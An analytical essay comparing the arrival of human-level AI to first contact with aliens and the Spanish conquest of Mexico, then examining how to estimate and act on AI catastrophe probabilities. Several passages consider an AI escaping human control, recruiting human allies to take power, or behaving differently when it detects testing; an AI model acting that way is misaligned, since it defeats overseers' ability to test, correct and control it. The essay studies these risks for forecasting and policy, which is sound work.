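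Baum and colleagues complain that many discussions assume a particular scenario that "derives from the hopes and fears of the author". They also warn that the many harmful scenarios on their own list don't make harm likely, because the number of scenarios depends on how finely they divide the possibilities. They give no probabilities, and they expect that estimating them would be difficult without observations of aliens.

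Both warnings apply to AI. Altman has reason to hope that superintelligence will go well, since his company is trying to build it, and Yudkowsky has feared it for most of his career. A reader can ask whether each man would accept the same kind of reasoning if it led to the opposite conclusion, though these hopes and fears don't show that either is wrong.

Baum and colleagues do tentatively conclude that any aliens we meet will probably be far more advanced than we are, because people have had radio for only about a century. If civilisations typically last a million years after inventing radio, for example, the chance of meeting one in its first hundred years is 1 in 10,000. The result of contact with such advanced aliens would depend mostly on what they wanted.

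They also find it somewhat reassuring that we haven't seen any aliens yet. A civilisation that could keep expanding exponentially through the galaxy would probably have reached us by now, so any aliens we do meet are more likely to have learned to use resources sustainably and may not need Earth's. But these aliens might still be spreading as fast as they sustainably can, in which case they could use up Earth's resources and destroy anyone who got in the way.

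Aliens who reached us would probably have survived for a long time without ruining themselves, which is reassuring, but a new AI would have no such history. Distance might also protect us from aliens. If they live 50 light years away, sending them a question and getting an answer takes a century, whereas AI already runs on our computers and answers in seconds.

### Denning on historical analogies

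Since nobody has data about aliens, people use data about humans. In *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (2006), the anthropologist Kathryn Denning finds that scientists who search for extraterrestrial intelligence are more likely than scholars of human societies to rely on a single cultural analogy instead of comparing many cultures. Some writers, including Kurzweil, plot milestones in human history on a curve and extend it into the future. Denning suspects that some of them started with a theory about where history was going, chose milestones that fitted it, dismissed the rest as noise and then presented the curve as proof.

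She doesn't conclude that scientists should leave the subject to historians. Scientists can make bold guesses because they expect to test them later, whereas historians usually can't test their theories and so build them more cautiously. She considers bold guesses legitimate and useful in the search for aliens. Acting on bold guesses about human-level AI is riskier, because the test might be the catastrophe itself.

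Denning's *Impossible Predictions of the Unprecedented* (2013) warns that people easily draw more detail from an analogy than is useful. This is a particular danger when comparing AI to first contact, because an analogy normally applies knowledge of a familiar case to an unfamiliar one, and nobody is familiar with aliens. People who get a definite forecast from the comparison have usually added something else, such as a film or the European conquest of the Americas.

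In the early 1990s, a group of mainly historians advised NASA on the cultural side of its search for aliens. According to the agency's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015), they recommended treating analogies from human history as "rough guides", not precise predictors. They also thought researchers should focus on cases in which ideas passed within or between cultures, rather than on physical encounters.

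For an AI that only answers questions, the arrival of Greek and Arabic learning in western Europe in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries is probably a better comparison than an invasion. In 1210, Church authorities in Paris banned the teaching of Aristotle's works on nature, but by 1255 the university's arts faculty required its students to study them. The comparison is weaker for AI agents because, unlike books, they can act on their own.

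### Cortés and the Aztecs

When Stephen Hawking warned against alerting aliens to our existence, he compared contact with them to a physical encounter, Columbus's arrival in the Americas. According to The Space Review, native populations across the Western Hemisphere fell by up to 90% after such contacts, and Denning considers this a poor model for meeting extraterrestrials.

Writers on AI often compare its arrival to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés landed there in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by August 1521 he had taken Tenochtitlan, the capital of an Aztec empire of several million people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in 2020 that conquests like this show that a small force can sometimes take over a large region quickly, even with only somewhat better technology and strategy. If he is right, an AI could be dangerous well before it was vastly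 superior to people.

But smallpox helped Cortés. It reached the capital in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac and a large part of the population before the final siege. The Aztecs had no immunity because their ancestors had lived apart from Europe's diseases for thousands of years. The population fall of up to 90% therefore shows mainly how deadly new diseases were, and very little about what happens when people meet a superior intelligence. An AI would not have this advantage unless it made a disease or got someone to make one.

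Cortés also had local allies. In June 1520, the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of the capital and killed hundreds of them. When Cortés came back, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards but tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other places whose people hated Aztec rule. The conquest was partly a rebellion, so it is weak evidence that better technology alone is enough to conquer a society. However, an AI could also find allies by offering some people help against their rivals.

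Finally, the two sides had similar motives. Cortés wanted gold, land, titles and converts, and the leaders of Tlaxcala wanted to defeat their enemies. They could make a deal because each understood roughly what the other wanted. An AI might have no interest in gold or territory, so we can't infer from Cortés that it would attack. Nor can we infer that it would keep a bargain, since it might want something that nobody thought to offer.

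Other encounters between distant peoples ended differently. Norse settlers reached North America around 1000 but soon left, partly because of fighting with the people who lived there, according to the sagas. In the early fifteenth century, Chinese fleets carrying thousands of men visited East Africa, exchanged gifts and went home. Portuguese traders reached Japan in 1543. The Japanese copied their guns and expelled the Portuguese in 1639. A forecaster who looks only at Cortés largely determines her answer by her choice of example, which is why Denning objects to relying on a single analogy.

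### When species meet

Ecologists have far more encounters to study, and many of them end peacefully. Clownfish and sea anemones protect each other, an example of mutualism. Many wild mammals that live near people avoid them by becoming more active at night. Other species hardly affect each other. Baum and colleagues imagine aliens who pass by Earth without our noticing, much as a sea anemone does not notice a diver photographing it.

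A species that spreads widely in a new place may do little harm or a great deal. The cattle egret, an African bird, crossed to South America in the late nineteenth century and has since spread over much of the Americas. It eats insects that grazing cattle disturb, and few local birds fed this way. Baum and colleagues suggest that an extraterrestrial species could similarly find an unoccupied place in Earth's ecosystems. But the brown tree snake, which reached Guam after the Second World War, probably in military cargo, wiped out most of the island's native forest birds.

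With so many cases, ecologists can estimate base rates. Under the rough "tens rule", about one in ten introduced species establishes itself and about one in ten of those becomes a pest, or one in a hundred overall. Later counts for vertebrates were much higher. About half established themselves and about half of those spread widely, or one in four overall, though not all of them did much damage. The rate therefore differs between groups, and even with thousands of cases we can't tell which group AI would belong to, if any.

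Mutualism may also end when one side no longer needs the other. Americans kept about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 but only about 3 million in 1960. The number fell because cars and tractors took over the animals' work, not because people had turned against them. Likewise, if an AI needed people to run power stations and chip factories, that need would protect them only until machines could do the work.

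### How AI differs from aliens

Aliens would arrive with goals that we had no part in forming, whereas developers choose how to train an AI and can change the training if they don't like the result. They can also train two models in different ways and see which behaves better, which makes conditional forecasts more reliable. But they can't write goals directly into an AI, so they may not know its goals even though they built it. Unconditional forecasts can even be harder than they would be for aliens, because the outcome depends on choices that companies and governments haven't made yet. Such choices wouldn't affect the design of Alexander's starship.

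Today's leading AI models also learn from human text, so they already use human languages and hold a great deal of information about what people want. This makes their everyday behaviour much more predictable than that of aliens. For example, someone who asks a model for a soup recipe will almost certainly get one. By contrast, Baum and colleagues think people and aliens might at first be able to discuss only mathematics, and might never understand each other.

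It is less clear that learning from human text makes an AI's goals more predictable. Carlsmith expects AI to be "wearing human costumes". Developers train it to seem human, and it may have its own reasons to seem more human than it is. A good understanding of people and their institutions would also make a hostile AI more dangerous.

AI also arrives in stages. Carlsmith remembers wondering what kind of mind he was dealing with when he first used GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. In 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot that told people it wanted to be alive, and soon restricted it. People could study each of these systems before more capable ones arrived. This makes the outcome more predictable if the dangers grow as gradually as the abilities do. But if some dangers appear only when an AI is capable enough to escape human control, a series of safe models is weak evidence that the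 next one will be safe, just as Treadwell's first twelve summers with bears were weak evidence that he would survive the thirteenth.

Researchers can test an AI before releasing it, which they could not do with aliens before first contact. Suppose an AI does nothing harmful in 3,000 independent tests. If its true rate of harm were one in 1,000 tasks, the probability of this result would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, so the researchers can be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. But if people give the AI ten million tasks a day, a rate just under one in 1,000 would still mean almost 10,000 harmful acts a day.

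The calculation also assumes that the AI behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which may be false if it can tell the difference. Researchers can also look inside the AI, but they understand only part of what they find. Carlsmith compares this to seeing the nerves of tiny transparent sea creatures through their skin: "We've got neurons for days. But what are we seeing?" Testing makes common behaviour much more predictable, but it helps much less in predicting rare or deliberately hidden behaviour.

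Finally, there will probably be many copies of each AI, and many rival models. Copies tend to share the same faults, so they may all fail on the same day, and watching a million copies do the same task is closer to watching one AI than to watching a million different people. Rival models could expose each other's misconduct, which makes it less likely that a single AI decides everything, but competition between their developers could reduce testing. Baum and colleagues point out that aliens might be divided too, and that an encounter could change course if a new faction took power. Having many rivals makes events harder to predict, even if it makes some extreme outcomes less likely.

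Most of these differences give researchers ways to learn about AI that they don't have for aliens. Human-level AI is therefore more predictable than first contact, at least while it remains close to human ability and people can test it. The comparison is more accurate for a superintelligence that people can't test reliably and whose reasoning they can't follow.

### Can forecasters do without analogies?

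Some critics think people should largely stop using analogies to argue about AI. One popular analogy compares developing AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but could tear off your face as an adult. The critics ask why nobody chooses a golden retriever, which people also raise and which hardly ever does this. They suspect that people choose the animal to suit a conclusion they have already reached. The listener then gets a vivid picture but no evidence about how AI systems work.

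*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* explains that arguments by analogy infer that what is true of B is also true of A, because A is sufficiently similar to B in the relevant ways. In its example, governments regulate cigarettes, and AI resembles cigarettes in that it might do more harm than good, so governments should regulate AI too. An objector has to find a difference that affects the conclusion, and the fact that people smoke cigarettes but not AI doesn't affect it.

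Defenders of analogies reply that every forecast of something new relies on one. Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity, Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution, and Kurzweil assumes that the future will resemble the past closely enough for his curves to continue. Even critics of analogies may predict that AI will grow up inside human society and make friends with people, which sounds a lot like an analogy to children.

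The defenders are right that forecasters can't avoid analogies, but some analogies are easier to check than others. Economists can measure whether AI spreads through companies as slowly as electric motors did, but nobody can check whether AI behaves like an alien, because nobody knows anything about aliens. Some people count this in the comparison's favour, because they think nobody will mistake it for a detailed model. That argument is less convincing because people have seen so many films about aliens that they may already have specific ideas of how aliens behave.

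The first-contact comparison supports the conclusion that the outcome could be very good, very bad or hardly noticeable. The same is true of any newcomer with great power and unknown goals, whether alien or AI. This counts equally against being confident of safety merely because no invention has killed everyone before, or of disaster merely because AI would be a strange new kind of mind.

We can't use the comparison to estimate how likely each outcome is, because nobody knows how likely each would be with aliens. One person might give Alexander's starship a 1% chance of killing everyone and another might give it 60%, and both could accept every similarity between the ship and human-level AI. They would need to learn something about the crew to settle their disagreement about the ship. For AI, they can start by studying existing systems, though they may still disagree about how much they can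 infer from those systems about more capable ones.

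## What probabilities can be given when so little is known

If nobody knows how likely the possible outcomes of human-level AI are, a forecaster might refuse to give probabilities, call every outcome unlikely, or treat them all as equally likely. Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander argued about this in 2023, and each tried to derive a probability, or something close to one, from ignorance alone.

### Cowen's case

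Cowen set out his radical agnosticism in the Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He thinks most living Americans have never experienced truly radical technological change, and that AI will bring it. He argues that nobody at the start of printing or the fossil-fuel era had much idea what would follow, and that nobody is good at predicting even the medium-term effects of such technologies. He concludes that people should take the agnostic view that "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely" rather than answer forecasts of extinction on their own terms.

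Cowen also explains why thoughtful people become pessimistic. Destruction is easier than creation, and easier to describe. Describing a good future requires explaining how work, government and family life would fit together, while a disaster can be described in one sentence. He therefore expects people who reason about the future from a blank slate to become gloomier the longer they continue, and to mistake their ease in describing disasters for an ability to predict them.

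The historical claim is partly right, since the archbishop of Mainz foresaw some effects of printing but not the Reformation. This fits Cowen's view that people can predict the short term imperfectly and the long term hardly at all.

The claim about pessimism is weaker. Disasters may well be easier to describe, but this doesn't make them less likely. Long discussion doesn't always make people more pessimistic, either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week discussion, the worried group became slightly less worried, and Kurzweil has remained optimistic through decades of arguing about AI.

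### Does Cowen say it will be fine?

In his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander accuses Cowen of reasoning that because we have no idea how AI will go, it will be fine.

Cowen's text supports only part of this charge. He never says that AI is safe because its outcome is uncertain. He expects a lot of disruption, supports alignment research and has funded some of it. He recommends that we "take the plunge", but mainly because he thinks the old stability is ending whatever anyone decides about AI. Alexander quotes the unlikely scenarios and then the recommendation, but omits the paragraphs between them in which Cowen gives this reason, so the inference looks cruder than it is.

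But Cowen draws conclusions that his agnosticism rules out. He calls extinction by AI "a distant possibility", and he expects the good effects of AI to outweigh the bad considerably. If nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, he can't foresee either of these things. He could reply that fire and printing turned out well on the whole, but then he would be arguing from a base rate, which pessimists can do too.

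Alexander also asks what Cowen means by "distant". It could mean 1%, 5% or 33%, which is Alexander's own estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Until Cowen gives at least a rough figure, nobody can tell whether he disagrees with the people he is criticising.

Some people go further than Cowen and treat any unproven danger as if its probability were zero. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the COVID-19 pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was no evidence against such spread either.

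### Counting outcomes

A forecaster who gives every outcome the same probability can change her probability of catastrophe by dividing the outcomes differently, without learning anything about AI. This is a problem for one reading of Cowen, that extinction must have a small probability because it is one scenario among a great many. Suppose she starts with three outcomes, utopian, catastrophic and inert, so that catastrophe gets 1/3. If she divides utopia into four kinds, according to whether people devote themselves mainly to science, art, leisure or exploring space, there are six outcomes and catastrophe gets 1/6. If she divides catastrophe into four kinds instead, it gets 4/6.

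Cowen is still right that every specific scenario is unlikely, because this is true of anything described in enough detail. If someone leaves an unlocked bicycle outside a railway station for a year, the chance that a particular thief will take it on a particular Tuesday is tiny, but the bicycle will probably be stolen. Catastrophe can also happen in many ways, so it can be likely even if each way is unlikely.

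Alexander makes much the same objection to counting scenarios, but his own rule for total ignorance has the same fault. He says that someone with no idea whether "bloxors are greeblic" (both words are invented) should give the claim a probability of 50%. Suppose all we know about bloxors is that they come in a single colour. By Alexander's rule, "bloxors are red", "bloxors are blue" and "bloxors are green" would each get 50%, which adds up to 150%. At most one of these claims can be true, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%.

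The rule gives a definite answer only if we have already decided to divide the possibilities into a claim and its denial. For AI, dividing the outcomes into "catastrophe or no catastrophe" gives 1/2, dividing them into the three families gives 1/3, and ignorance gives us no reason to prefer either division. Alexander mainly argues that anyone who gives a low probability needs a reason for it. He is right, but anyone who gives 50% needs a reason too. He says his own 33% came from thinking about the question at length, so he doesn't rely on the rule.

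A similar problem arises with quantities. *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an argument from the philosopher Jake Chandler that we can adapt to AI. Suppose a forecaster knows only that AI will take over all office work at a steady pace, and that this will take between 10 and 100 years. If she spreads her probability evenly over the number of years, the chance that it takes less than 18 years is about 9%. But she could describe the same knowledge by saying that AI will take over between 1% and 10% of the work each year. If she spreads her probability evenly over these speeds instead, the chance is about 50%.

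### Choosing a base rate

Base rates look more solid because they come from real events, but so few cases can't justify certainty. Taken literally, Alexander's hundred or so harmless inventions give a risk of 0%, while his dozen or so replaced hominids give a risk of 100%.

A rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace avoids such certainty. If something happened in s cases out of n, the rule gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that it will happen in the next case. For inventions this is 1/102, or about 1%, and for hominids it is 13/14, or about 93%. A forecaster who thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the hominids are the right comparison, and a 0.9 chance that the inventions are, gets about 10%. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she gets 47%. The answer depends almost entirely on how she weighs the two comparisons, and neither record helps her choose the weights. Laplace's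 rule also assumes that every possible frequency was equally likely beforehand, so it doesn't fully escape the problem of equal weights.

A narrower reference class isn't necessarily better. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from the number of people AI has killed so far. This would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but the estimate would describe current AI, not the future systems people are worried about.

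To choose a reference class, a forecaster has to say what would cause the outcome. The inventions are a good comparison if people keep control of AI as they did of engines, and the hominids are a better one if AI competes with people for land and energy and is better at getting them. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about these premises, so choosing a base rate means taking a side in their argument without examining it.

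### Allowing for a flawed argument

A forecaster who does examine an argument still has to allow for mistakes in it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how. When an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

X means the catastrophe happens, and A means the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A), which we can call the fallback, is the probability if it is flawed.

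Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is flawed.

Experts make such mistakes even when lives depend on the answer. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The physicists had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium.

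Safety arguments can also be flawed and still reach the right conclusion. Before physicists in New York state began colliding heavy atoms in 2000, some people feared that the collisions might destroy the Earth. Others replied that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions throughout space for billions of years and the Earth was still here. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had been destroyed, so its survival was poor evidence that the collisions were safe. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. Finding a flaw in an argument for safety or for disaster therefore doesn't prove the opposite conclusion.

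The formula can be applied to both sides of the debate about AI. Suppose an alarming argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe and is 70% likely to be sound, and the fallback is 10%. The overall probability is 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 72%. Suppose instead that a reassuring argument implies a 0.1% chance and is 90% likely to be sound, with the same fallback. The overall probability is 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1.1%. Other fallbacks give other results:

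| Fallback | Alarming argument (99%, 70% likely to be sound) | Reassuring argument (0.1%, 90% likely to be sound) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 72% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 84% | 5.1% |

The fallback makes little difference to someone who finds the alarming argument convincing. The probability that the argument is sound matters far more. If it is 30% instead of 70%, the result with a 10% fallback drops to 37%. Even 70% is generous for an argument with several premises. Yudkowsky and Soares need four, and if each has a 90% probability given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true is only 66%.

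Even if someone finds the reassuring argument convincing, over 90% of her 1.1% estimate comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. To get close to 0.1%, she needs a second argument that could fail only for different reasons. If it is also 90% likely to be sound, the probability that both fail is 1%, and the overall risk is about 0.2%. Pinker's argument that AI will lack ambition and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that it will spread slowly are partly independent in this way, though both rely on companies being careful.

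The alarming argument and the reassuring one can't both be sound, so nobody can consistently accept both columns of figures. A forecaster who takes both arguments seriously has to divide her credence between them. If she gives the alarming argument 0.1, the reassuring one 0.6, and the possibility that both are flawed 0.3, her probability of catastrophe is about 13%. Moving 0.1 from the reassuring argument to the alarming one raises it to 23%.

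### Where the fallback comes from

The 10% is an assumption, and Ord and colleagues consider the fallback the hardest term in their formula to estimate. One source for the 10% is a remark by Ben Garfinkel, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel. He thinks that when people first hear of a possible huge threat to human survival, they can reasonably start by giving it around a 10% chance of ending in an existential catastrophe unless somebody acts.

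Garfinkel starts with a low credence that AI will kill everyone and expects people who are worried to persuade him to raise it. He notes that some people who are very worried instead ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone, which assumes a high starting credence that evidence would have to lower. The two base rates don't settle which starting point is right, since they give 1% and 93%. Surveys of researchers don't help much either, because the respondents have already heard the arguments, so using their answers as the starting credence counts those arguments twice.

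The fallback probability should also depend on why Yudkowsky and Soares's argument fails. 10% may be too high if training reliably makes AI care about people, because most of the remaining risk would then come from people misusing it. It may be too low if the argument fails only because people could defeat a hostile AI, since the world would still contain AI that was trying to take power.

Garfinkel's main observation is that the existential risks that worry specialists most tend to be the hardest to analyse. Suppose people start with a 10% credence in each of ten unrelated threats. Researchers then come to understand nine of them and find them harmless. The tenth stays at 10% because nobody can analyse it, and it is now by far the most worrying of the ten, although nobody has discovered anything new about it.

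Garfinkel thinks this may explain much of the concern about AI. Climate researchers have testable models and records of how societies and species coped with past temperature changes, while people who study the risk from AI have to rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments and the behaviour of systems that may be very different from future ones. He doesn't conclude that the concern is irrational. Someone who believes that a clearer understanding would probably reassure her can still worry more about AI than about a danger she already understands, because of the small chance that a clearer understanding would alarm her.

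This reasoning needs a limit, or it would justify worrying about everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that since nobody knows of a mechanism by which it would, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. For AI, people have described such mechanisms and researchers have seen parts of them in existing systems, so the fallback probability should be higher than it is for the pencil, though how much higher is a matter of judgement.

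### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore such probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

A forecaster can use past cases, as a car insurer does. Insurers' estimates might differ by 20% depending on which past data they use, but that is good enough for their purposes. People have tried to estimate the chance of extinction by AI from animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these is informative about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

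A forecaster can also calculate the probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can work out how often large ones occur, and they use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests.

Finally, a forecaster can ask people to trust her judgement because of her record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no record could show whether she is good at estimating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first reports it accurately, but the second never gives a figure below 1%, and so could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get a better Brier score.

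They also object on political grounds that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the release of certain AI models burdens companies and users, and it owes them a better reason than a number somebody guessed. Extinction would be so terrible that multiplying its harm by even a guessed probability of 1% could seem to justify almost any restriction.

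Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replies on behalf of forecasters in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events are useful and can inform policy. A more basic reply is that governments can't avoid judging how likely a disaster is, because doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the *Challenger* space shuttle. In January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. They had no large trials to support a precise probability, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. NASA launched the shuttle, and all seven astronauts died.

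A decision can imply a probability even if the people making it have never discussed one. As a rough example, suppose a safety measure would cost $50 billion and halve the risk of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. The measure is worth its cost if half the probability of disaster, multiplied by $100 trillion, is more than $50 billion, which is true for any probability above 0.1%. A government that rejects the measure because it costs too much is therefore acting as if the probability were below 0.1%.

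This reply shows that governments need some view of the risk, but it doesn't make anybody's estimate reliable. The decision implies only that the probability is above or below 0.1%, and a government might also reject the measure for other reasons, such as a principle about freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a published estimate of 10% deserves no special authority. Their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is weaker, because it is also a forecast about an event without precedent. A reader objected in the comments on AI as Normal Technology that uncertainty applies to both sides' claims. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence that the risk is low.

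Another reader raised a problem that better estimates wouldn't solve. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth and were sure engineers could divert it, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the diversion because the probability was so low. A single probability of catastrophe from AI likewise includes a guess about what governments will do. This is another reason to give governments conditional forecasts instead.

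### Ranges in place of single numbers

Some philosophers think people with little evidence should have an *imprecise credence*, which is a set of probabilities instead of a single one. People usually summarise the set as a range, such as 2% to 40%. The philosopher James Joyce compares it to a committee whose members each hold a precise credence consistent with the evidence. When new evidence arrives, each member updates her own credence.

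Ranges can show how much evidence there is as well as which way it points. Suppose someone has seen one coin land heads in about fifty of a hundred tosses, and has never seen a second coin tossed. A single credence in heads would be 0.5 for both coins. With ranges, it is 0.5 for the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the second. Many people would rather bet on the first coin, and ranges can explain why that is reasonable. Ranges also help the forecaster who wondered how long AI would take to replace office workers. She can include every way of spreading her probability between 10 and 100 years, so she does not have to choose arbitrarily between years and speeds.

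Ranges have a drawback too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. People who start with a wide enough range can't learn from evidence. Suppose researchers find evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will be catastrophic as if it won't. By the usual rule for updating probabilities, a credence of 1% rises to 9%, and one of 50% rises to 91%. But credences of 0% and 100% don't move, so a range of 0% to 100% stays the same however much evidence of this kind the researchers find. To learn from it, they have to start with a narrower range, whose ends can be as arbitrary as a single number.

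New information can also make a range wider. Suppose a friend picks a subject you know nothing about, writes a true sentence about it on the heads side of a fair coin and the opposite on the tails side, and tosses the coin. Before you look, your credence that it landed heads is 0.5. You then read the sentence facing up. The coin landed heads only if this sentence is true, and you have no idea whether it is, so your credence in heads now ranges from 0 to 1.

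A range of probabilities may also fail to settle what someone should do. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines offering someone two bets on a coin she has never seen tossed. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Each bet alone could be good or bad, depending on which probability in her range she uses, so she might refuse both, even though accepting both would guarantee her $5. Elga later acknowledged that some rules for deciding with ranges require her to accept both, but philosophers disagree about which rule is best.

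Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a related method for policymakers. He imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so he puts our "Belief" in rolling a star at 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the "Plausibility" of rolling a star is 4/6. The gap between the two shows how much we don't know. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three sides we have seen has a star.

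Lohn applies this to the institute's two groups, whose probabilities of an existential catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%. He shows that people could disagree this much and still agree on how strong the evidence for catastrophe is. Suppose both groups put that evidence at 0.0005 on a scale where evidence for, evidence against and ignorance add up to 1. If the worried group puts the evidence against at 0.0015, the share of its evidence that points to catastrophe is 0.0005/0.002, or 25%. If the sceptics put the evidence against at 0.4995, their share is 0.0005/0.5, or 0.1%. The groups would then disagree only about the strength of the evidence against catastrophe. Their stated reasons suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for it, but nobody asked them the questions that would separate the two disagreements.

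Asking experts separately for the evidence on each side would be easy, and it could show what they actually disagree about. Combining their answers is harder. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's credence represents ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If it represents confidence that there will be no catastrophe, one common method gives a combined Belief of about 4%. Lohn also admits the experts would still be trying to put numbers on something they can't know.

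A range of probabilities is most useful when every number in it leads to the same decision. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe between 2% and 40% can approve the $50 billion safety measure without narrowing the range, because any probability above 0.1% justifies it. If the measure cost $5 trillion and had the same effect, the probability would have to be above 10% to justify it. Her range falls on both sides of 10%, so she would need either more evidence or some other way to decide.

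## How to act without a reliable forecast

A government that can't narrow its range of probabilities still has to decide whether to let companies build human-level AI as fast as they can, or to make them wait while researchers prepare. There are several rules for such decisions, and some of them need no probabilities. Suppose, as an invented example, that the government scores the results on a scale where 0 is a world about as good as today's:

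| | Good | Inert | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Delay to prepare | 80 | −10 | −300 |

The columns describe how AI would turn out if companies proceeded. Delay subtracts 20 points if AI would have been good, because people get the benefits later, and 10 points if it would have been inert, because the preparations cost money. The −300 is the expected value if preparations would prevent seven catastrophes in ten and leave the world as it is now in those seven cases, since 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−1,000) = −300.

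### Four decision rules

To find the *expected value* of an option, multiply each payoff by its probability and add up the results. If the probability of catastrophe is p, and good and inert outcomes share the rest equally, then:

- Proceeding is worth 50 × (1 − p) − 1,000p.
- Delaying is worth 35 × (1 − p) − 300p.

Delay has the higher expected score when p is above about 2%. If the preparations would prevent only one catastrophe in twenty, delay scores −950 in the last column, and p must be above about 23% for delay to have the higher expected score.

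The threshold has risen elevenfold without any new evidence about how dangerous AI is. Two people who disagree about whether the risk is 5% or 20% may therefore do better to discuss how well preparation works. If it works well, both should delay, and if it hardly works, both should proceed. The threshold also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If both catastrophic payoffs in the table were a hundred times worse, the threshold would fall from 2% to 0.02%.

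Under the *best worst case* rule, the government picks the option whose worst result is least bad. It would delay, because −300 is better than −1,000, and it would still delay if preparation improved the catastrophic payoff only to −999. The rule needs no probabilities, but someone who followed it in daily life would never take a train to a friend's wedding, because the train might crash.

Under the *least regret* rule, the government works out how far each option could fall short of the best choice for the outcome that occurs, then picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. Proceeding could fall short by up to 700 points and delaying by up to 20, so the government delays. It would still delay if preparation prevented only one catastrophe in twenty, because proceeding could then fall short by up to 50 points.

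Oddly, an option nobody would choose can change the decision under this rule. In the version with −950, suppose somebody proposes a crash programme with payoffs of 150, −100 and −1,000. If AI turns out well, the best choice is now worth 150, so delaying falls short by 70 and proceeding by 50. The crash programme could fall short by 100. The government would therefore switch from delaying to proceeding.

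Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described *robust decision making* in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book from the research organisation RAND. An analyst starts with a plan instead of a forecast, tests it in many models that make different assumptions, finds the assumptions under which it does badly, and looks for a way to fix it. The aim is a plan that does tolerably well across many models, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Lempert and colleagues later tested the long-term plan of a water agency in southern California. The plan did badly mainly if the climate became drier and less rain soaked into the ground, so they tried versions in which the agency watched for those conditions and saved or recycled more water if they appeared.

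For the AI example, nine models will do. The table shows how many points of expected value delay gains or loses compared with proceeding:

| Effect of delay | Catastrophe 1% likely | 10% likely | 40% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents seven catastrophes in ten | −8 | +57 | +271 |
| Prevents one in twenty | −14 | −9 | +11 |
| Makes the danger a tenth worse | −16 | −24 | −49 |

In the bottom row, a less careful rival gets ahead during the delay, with a catastrophic payoff of −1,100. If the government will accept a plan that falls up to 25 points short of the better one, delay is acceptable in eight of the nine models and proceeding in seven. If the tolerance is only 20 points, each is acceptable in seven. Someone still has to use judgement to choose the models and the tolerance. But the method shows that proceeding does very badly if preparation works and catastrophe is fairly likely, and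 that delay does badly if it helps a careless rival. The government could then look for a kind of delay that rivals would join.

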